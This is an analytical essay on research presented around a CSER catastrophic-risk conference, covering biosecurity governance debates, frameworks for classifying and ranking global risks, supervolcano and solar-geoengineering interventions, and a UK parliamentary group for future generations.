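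Since nobody can list every dangerous combination in advance, they recommend systems that can withstand a shock from any source. Such systems have varied parts, spare capacity and divisions that stop a failure from spreading. In 2021, a House of Lords committee reached a similar view in *Preparing for extreme risks*, which urges the UK government to rely less on forecasting separate risks and more on general preparedness.

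### Husbands and Shinwari on responsible science

The biology session covered research that someone could misuse, and therefore the conduct of scientists themselves. Neither the title nor the content of Piers Millett's talk has been found. His writing from about that time dealt with gaps in the international governance of dual-use research.

Husbands had already made the argument of her Cambridge talk in *Responsibilities or Requirements* (2014), and she later expanded it for the special issue. Security officials and diplomats naturally begin with requirements, meaning what treaties and laws say a scientist must do. Husbands preferred to begin with responsibilities, meaning what a scientist should do as a member of the profession. A biologist would then think about possible misuse for much the same reason she avoids plagiarism. Husbands thought this would make scientists part of the solution,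 and in the later paper she claimed it works better than starting with rules, especially at first contact. She called the two approaches "not mutually exclusive" and did not want to abolish the rules.

Shinwari had been trying something similar in Pakistan. His talk was to cover "successes and failures", and his earlier project reports describe some of both. *Survey and Awareness of Dual Use Education in Pakistan* (Shinwari 2015) describes a survey of 619 university life-science teachers, mainly in two provinces. More than 80% had heard of biosafety and bioethics, but only 53% had heard of dual-use research. About 85% knew of no national rule against the misuse of their science. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites research that also found little awareness in other countries, including Britain, the United States and Kenya.

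About 90% of the teachers considered these topics important for students, yet 63% had no plans to change their courses. Shinwari took this as unwillingness, but the question asked only about plans. Some teachers may have been willing but held back by a lack of teaching materials, which 66% of them reported.

His workshops for young researchers combined lectures with group work. At one in Islamabad in March 2014, with 74 participants, some groups discussed biosecurity while others discussed plagiarism and the right to publish, which put Husbands's framing into practice. The organisers handed out questionnaires at 9:00 and again at 12:30. These can show whether participants learned something that morning, but not whether they behaved differently years later. Shinwari (2016), *Understanding of BWC by Academia in developing countries*, a set of slides from four months before the conference, still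 gives surveys before and after each workshop as the measure of impact. The slides also list duties for scientists, such as teaching the relevant law, reporting suspected violations and setting an example to those they supervise.

### Evans's caution, and his differences with Husbands

The title of Evans's talk, "Words Of Caution On Making Objects Of Security Concern", closely matches a paper he submitted six days later. In *The Construction of New Security Concerns in the Life Sciences* (2017), he argues that governments had thought hard about how to control dangerous research but not enough about how they decide what is dangerous. US policy had labelled a small category of research "dual use research of concern". Evans thought the label was useful for the few cases it covered but also encouraged everyone to assume that all other research was harmless.

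Evans had described the policy's gaps that autumn in *Biosecurity Governance for the Real World*, an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. The policy covered only federally funded work that involved an agent on a fixed list and one of seven kinds of experiment. Several of the projects that had led officials to create the category would have fallen outside it. Evans blamed the idea that knowledge comes in separate pieces that a government can release or withhold. Much of what a scientist knows is skill acquired in a laboratory, so the danger depends on people's training, resources and intentions as well as on what they publish.

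Evans's main example was a dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu. In late 2011, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, a US advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish them only after removing certain details. Evans wrote that the board's worries eased once the researchers added an account of their safety measures and the expected public health benefits, and he concluded that the solution had been to communicate more. That is true of the board, which needed the context to make a judgement, but it is less clear that the additions made the papers any less useful to someone with bad intentions.

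Evans agreed with Husbands that talking to scientists about "responsible research" would probably work better than talking to them about security, but they differed over who should judge the danger. Husbands's approach relies heavily on each researcher's conscience. Evans held that communities are better placed to judge than individuals, and wanted biologists and intelligence agencies to build lasting trust. Shinwari's survey gives Evans some support, because conscience is not much help to people who do not think the question applies to them. About 75% of the teachers thought they had never conducted, managed or taught research with dual-use potential, although the US advisory board had said that virtually all life-science research arguably has it.

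Husbands could answer that she offered a starting point, and that few biologists will confide in an intelligence agency until they accept that misuse is their concern. She also did not think that individuals could settle every case. In her later slides, *Promoting Responsible Science*, she described risk assessment as "contested" and wanted social scientists to help with it. Evans would probably reply that a profession which teaches responsibility entirely on its own terms will keep treating security as an intrusion. He proposed including security in students' training from the start and letting the public debate what counts as a threat.

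Husbands was more convincing on how to start the conversation, and Evans on what its participants have to decide. Neither had much evidence about which arrangements prevent harm. Evans, Beal and colleagues, including CSER's Ó hÉigeartaigh, acknowledged in *Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance* (2020) that people often do not evaluate or compare new ways of governing biology.

Recent American experience supports Evans's criticism but also shows a danger in his remedy. Gillum objected in Issues in Science and Technology (2025) that new measures still used a "static model of risk" built around materials such as pathogens. He also reported that an executive order with broad, undefined terms had led some researchers to abandon promising work and others to word their grant proposals vaguely to avoid review. With a list, a laboratory can at least tell whether its work is covered, and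 any system that asks scientists to worry about all research will need some other way to make that clear.

Evans was still making his case in 2026, when he called the American system "fragmented, reactive and outdated" at an event described in the *Advisor* of CSPO, a science-policy centre at Arizona State University. He said more than nine agencies were involved in gene synthesis alone. He supported a Senate bill from that February to strengthen screening of synthetic DNA orders, but considered it a very small part of what was needed.

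## Methods for studying global catastrophes in the papers that followed

Researchers who study global catastrophes have much less evidence to learn from than biologists who study laboratory accidents. Such catastrophes are very rare or have never happened, and nobody could learn by trial and error from one that ended humanity.

Even a long period without a catastrophe is consistent with both a very small risk and a very large one. By 2026, 81 years had passed since anyone used a nuclear weapon in war. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the probability of going 81 years without one would be 0.99^81, or about 44%. At 3.6% a year, that probability would still be about 5%, even though a nuclear war in the next century would be about 97% likely.

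In their introduction to the *Futures* special issue, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for a "systematic but creative" approach to such uncertainty. According to CSER's announcement, *CSER Special Issue*, the issue contains fifteen papers, apparently including the introduction. Besides the papers by Craig, Husbands, Kareiva and Carranza, and Aicardi and colleagues, the issue includes work on criminal prosecutions after disasters, chemical weapons that act on the brain, and the resilience of Korean cities. Not all of the papers began at the conference, so a paper's inclusion does not prove that it was presented at Clare College.

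### Breaking a catastrophe into parts

Most earlier researchers had traced one danger at a time, from its cause to the deaths. *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, instead describes each scenario by the critical system that breaks, how the harm spreads worldwide, and how people fail to prevent or limit it. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples include the climate, the human body and the food supply. CSER's page for the paper lists it among those presented at the conference, although its acknowledgements do not mention the event.

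If a laboratory accidentally releases a dangerous virus, the critical system is the human body. The virus spreads by copying itself and by travelling through the air and the world's airports. Failures can occur at several levels: a technician misjudges a risk, the laboratory has too few staff or rewards the wrong things, and no outside body monitors it properly. If the pandemic had instead started because a government spent too little on watching for animal diseases, the critical system and the means of spread would be the same, but the failures would differ. A vaccine might help in both cases, but better laboratory inspections would help only in the first.

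The classification also shows that very different dangers can have the same effects. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could each block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. A way to produce food without sunlight would help after all three, whereas deflecting asteroids would prevent only the first.

A measure that covers several dangers may not be the best investment. Three dangers with a 0.01% chance each have a combined chance of about 0.03%, while a single danger with a 1% chance is over 30 times as likely. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that priorities also depend on probability, cost and effectiveness, which their classification does not provide.

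The researchers hoped their table would reveal dangers nobody had thought of. However, they filled it in with eight scenarios chosen partly because they were familiar, and left out failures of prevention because these would have split each scenario into many smaller ones. An empty cell may mark an overlooked danger or just an impossible combination. The researchers also proposed that experts write short summaries for a central repository, which editors would keep up to date. They admitted that even a complete search would not rule out surprises.

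Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, thought that researchers were paying too much attention to sudden blows. They borrowed a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

In their words, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". Exposure links the two. An earthquake is a hazard, weak buildings are a vulnerability, and exposure comes from putting those buildings in an earthquake zone. The formula multiplies hazard, vulnerability and exposure, so a modest hazard can produce a large risk if society is fragile enough.

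A "boring apocalypse" is a slow collapse from several causes, none of which looks like the end of the world. Liu and colleagues give the example of the world's dependence on a few staple crops, grown in much the same way everywhere. Nobody set out to make the food supply fragile, but a crop disease could now do far more damage than it would in a more varied system. They classify this as a vulnerability through negligence. Others come from omission, such as the lack of an asteroid defence, or from intention. States that keep nuclear forces ready to launch on warning of an attack, for example, accept a risk of accidental war to make deterrence more credible. Some vulnerabilities, such as the need for food and air, come with being human, and law can do little about them.

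Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh mention research suggesting that asteroids and volcanoes have caused mass extinctions only when ecological communities had already lost some of their resilience. They want researchers to study both the triggering event and the condition of whatever it affects.

The evidence from human history is weaker. Past civilisations often declined slowly, but people survived and other societies carried on. Liu and colleagues answer that formerly separate civilisations have now merged, so there may be no unaffected neighbours next time. This makes a worldwide collapse easier to imagine, but does not show that it would be permanent. They say slow routes are potentially more likely than sudden ones, but give no estimate for either.

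The formula is also more of a reminder than a calculation, since its terms overlap and have no units. AI, for instance, appears in the authors' tables both as an intended vulnerability and as an indirect exposure. A government that adopted the approach would get a much longer list of concerns, from crop diseases to distrust of officials, and no way to rank them. The authors accept that the added complexity makes it harder to frame a response, and that trying to fix one weakness may create another.

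The editors of a 2024 anthology that reprinted the paper say that it was a conference presentation and that its approach is "now widely adopted". They work in the field, so they are not neutral judges, but other researchers have continued in the same direction. For example, *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, by Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, examines how the structure of the global system adds to the danger. Most of these researchers work at CSER, and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 classification, which the same anthology reprinted.

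### Ranking risks by colour

Astronomers use the Torino scale, a set of colours and numbers, to tell the public how worrying an asteroid is. In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) proposed a similar scale for every danger to humanity. Nothing found so far shows that they presented it at the conference.

| Colour | Chance of human extinction in the next 100 years | Example | Matching level of response |
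|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becomes a red giant | None |
| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | Asteroid impact | Minor tax incentives and programmes |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | Supervolcanic eruption | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | Full-scale nuclear war | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project |
| Red | 10% to 100% | Loss of control over AI | Rationing and strict regulation |
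| Purple | Imminent | A larger version of the Cuban missile crisis | An economy organised as if for total war |

Turchin and Denkenberger deliberately use wide probability bands. They cite an estimate that the chance of an accidental full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.02% and 7% a year. Over a century, that range becomes 2% to 99.9%, so a single figure would suggest false precision. Estimates based on history can also be misleading, because nobody is around to record the cases in which humanity died out. The exact figure often makes little difference to what people should do. For example, an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting the Earth calls for much the same effort as one with a 25% chance.

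Severity matters because a smaller disaster can lead to extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger assume a 10% chance that the collapse of civilisation becomes an existential catastrophe, and at least a 1% chance that a disaster that kills a billion people does. They put the chance of a supervolcanic eruption at about 0.1% per century. If the eruption caused civilisation to collapse, the existential risk would be 0.1% × 10%, or 0.01%, which is yellow. If it killed a billion people without causing a collapse, the risk would be 0.001%, on the border with green.

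Geologists' estimates of how often such eruptions happen range from about one every 20,000 years to one every 130,000. The chance per century is therefore between 0.5% and 0.08%, but the risk stays yellow unless eruptions are both rare and relatively mild. The scale is useful because its rating can stay the same despite a sixfold disagreement, although its 10% and 1% figures are guesses.

The scale works less well for AI. Turchin and Denkenberger use AI as their example of a red risk, with a chance of 10% to 100%. In a fuller version of the scale, they give it only a 1% to 10% chance, but rate it as able to destroy all life on Earth. The greater severity may explain the colour, but they give no rule for how much severity should count. They prefer to let users settle this in practice, so two experts could agree on the facts and still choose different colours.

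The responses in the last column come from a separate classification by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel. Including them makes the scale easy to understand, but it suggests that a more probable danger always justifies a more drastic response, even though a drastic measure such as rationing is poorly suited to keeping control of an AI system. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves object that a probability alone doesn't show whether anyone can prevent the danger. A colour has the same limitation unless someone adjusts it to account for prevention. No government or international body appears to have adopted the scale.

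### Deciding whether to intervene

In *Interventions that May Prevent or Mollify Supervolcanic Eruptions*, Denkenberger and Blair (2018) found only five earlier proposals for stopping a supervolcano, which most people assume is impossible, and extended the list to 64. These include letting magma out, strengthening the rock above it, breaking up the ash plume and provoking a smaller eruption. Denkenberger and Blair compared 38 qualitatively and did a technical analysis of the two they found most promising, putting water or soil on top of the magma chamber.

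Pressure in the chamber is supposed to build until it overcomes the rock above. Extra weight on top raises the pressure needed, so if pressure rises steadily, a load equal to a century's increase should delay the eruption by a century. Denkenberger and Blair estimated that building dams to hold the water would take one year of effort and spreading the soil would take 15. They considered these figures accurate to within a factor of ten, so the soil might take 150 years, longer than the intended delay.

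A reader commenting on Denkenberger's online announcement of the paper pointed out that an average delay of 100 years may not prevent many eruptions in the near future. If the pressure rises in large jumps about 1,000 years apart, the extra weight would lower the chance of an eruption in the next few decades by only about 10%. Denkenberger called this a good question but had done no further work on it. Patricia Gregg, a geologist, told the Illinois News Bureau that rising pressure is the usual explanation for eruptions but that supervolcanoes show little evidence of it. If she is right, the extra weight might not delay an eruption at all.

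Denkenberger and Blair left costs out of the paper. Denkenberger's rough estimates suggested that the soil or water would be worth the money even counting only the benefit to people alive today, but only if nobody prepared in any other way. He thought the first priority should be food that does not depend on sunlight, because it is probably cheaper and would also help after other catastrophes. If such food prevented 80% of the deaths from an eruption, stopping the eruption would be worth only about a fifth as much. The paper's main contribution is therefore to show that a problem many people had given up on has possible solutions, rather than to justify building dams at Yellowstone.

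Cassidy, Sandberg and Mani (2023) similarly concluded in *The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering* that such projects were too risky to use soon, but that there was a strong ethical case for research. People have already altered volcanoes on a smaller scale. After a cloud of carbon dioxide from Lake Nyos in Cameroon killed 1,700 people in 1986, engineers used pipes to release the remaining gas slowly, and they had finished by 2018. At Kelud in Indonesia, tunnels drained most of a crater lake, which made the mudflows from the 1951 eruption smaller. But the eruption blocked the tunnels, the lake refilled, and mudflows killed 300 people in 1966. A dam meant to delay an eruption for a century would also need maintenance for that long.

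It is unclear whether researching proposals to cool the planet would make the world safer. One proposal, stratospheric aerosol injection, would put fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. Halstead (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, asked whether anyone should study it. He assumed that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important, but acknowledged that this is controversial. CSER lists his paper among those from the conference.

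Halstead thought the particles could eliminate the environmental existential risk from climate change, which he put at arguably around 1%, and make wars over extreme warming less likely. He also thought other writers had overstated the risks of a country acting alone and of "termination shock", the rapid warming that would follow if the spraying suddenly stopped. But countries would have to agree for decades on how much to cool the planet, and any country that suffered a drought might blame the programme. Research could also make governments less willing to cut emissions.

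Suppose, for example, that research makes deployment 10 percentage points more likely, and that deployment removes a 1% existential risk. If deployment also adds a 0.5% risk through war, the research lowers the total risk by 0.05 percentage points. If deployment adds 1.5%, the research raises the total by the same amount. Nobody can estimate the risk of war well enough to choose between these figures, and any effect on emissions would have to be added.

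Halstead described this as "complex cluelessness", a term from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. There are good reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, unlike with a fair coin, where there is no reason to expect heads over tails and the two possibilities cancel out. He tentatively argued for research that would start with governance and security. That starting point is sensible because the risk of war could decide the answer. But he admitted that even this research might weaken efforts to cut emissions. The research may also fail to produce a usable estimate of how states would behave over half a century.

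In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2021) took up the same question. They could not say whether the cooling would be worse than the warming, but they thought it unwise to rely heavily on the cooling. Termination shock may also deserve more weight than Halstead gave it, because a war or pandemic that stopped the spraying would bring rapid warming when people were least able to cope.

The physics is also unsettled. *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, March 2026) is an interview with Dakota Gruener, whose organisation, Reflective, maps the gaps in knowledge about aerosol cooling. One gap is a twofold disagreement about basic aerosol physics.

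Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, wanted the field to stop taking ethical assumptions like Halstead's for granted. They criticised what they called its "techno-utopian approach", which relies heavily on the views that the best outcome has the greatest total wellbeing, that technology should transform human beings, and that the far future matters enormously. They considered this approach methodologically flawed and unrepresentative of what most people value, and they recommended more varied methods and democratic deliberation. Deliberation could help decide how much danger people should accept for the sake of future generations, but it would not reveal how often volcanoes erupt or whether aerosols would start a war, so it could only complement the methods used to study those questions.

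### A parliamentary group for future generations

A paper by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan produced the clearest practical result. They looked at how other countries represent future generations in government and what might suit the UK, where they thought nobody had properly made the case for such representation. They recommended an all-party parliamentary group, an informal group of members from several parties and both Houses, which could be set up without a new law. Such a group can hold meetings and publish reports but has no power over legislation.

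Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh write that the three authors launched the APPG for Future Generations in January 2018, but the group was already meeting before then. Its *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes its second meeting, which Martin Rees chaired on 19 July 2017 and which was held jointly with the parliamentary group on AI. Edward Felten, a former White House technology official, expected AI to remain specialised and to bring a series of small shocks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw a real chance of general AI within a few decades. Avin listed algorithms, hardware, data and the people who build AI systems as things governments could regulate. He thought hardware would be much easier to regulate than algorithms, because countries have very unequal shares of it.

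Meetings like this raised politicians' awareness, which Jones, O'Brien and Ryan had called an essential step, but awareness alone does not change laws or budgets. It is unclear whether the group still exists in late 2026, because all-party groups have to register again after a general election and the UK has held two since the launch, in 2019 and 2024. Parliament's current register of all-party groups would show whether it does.
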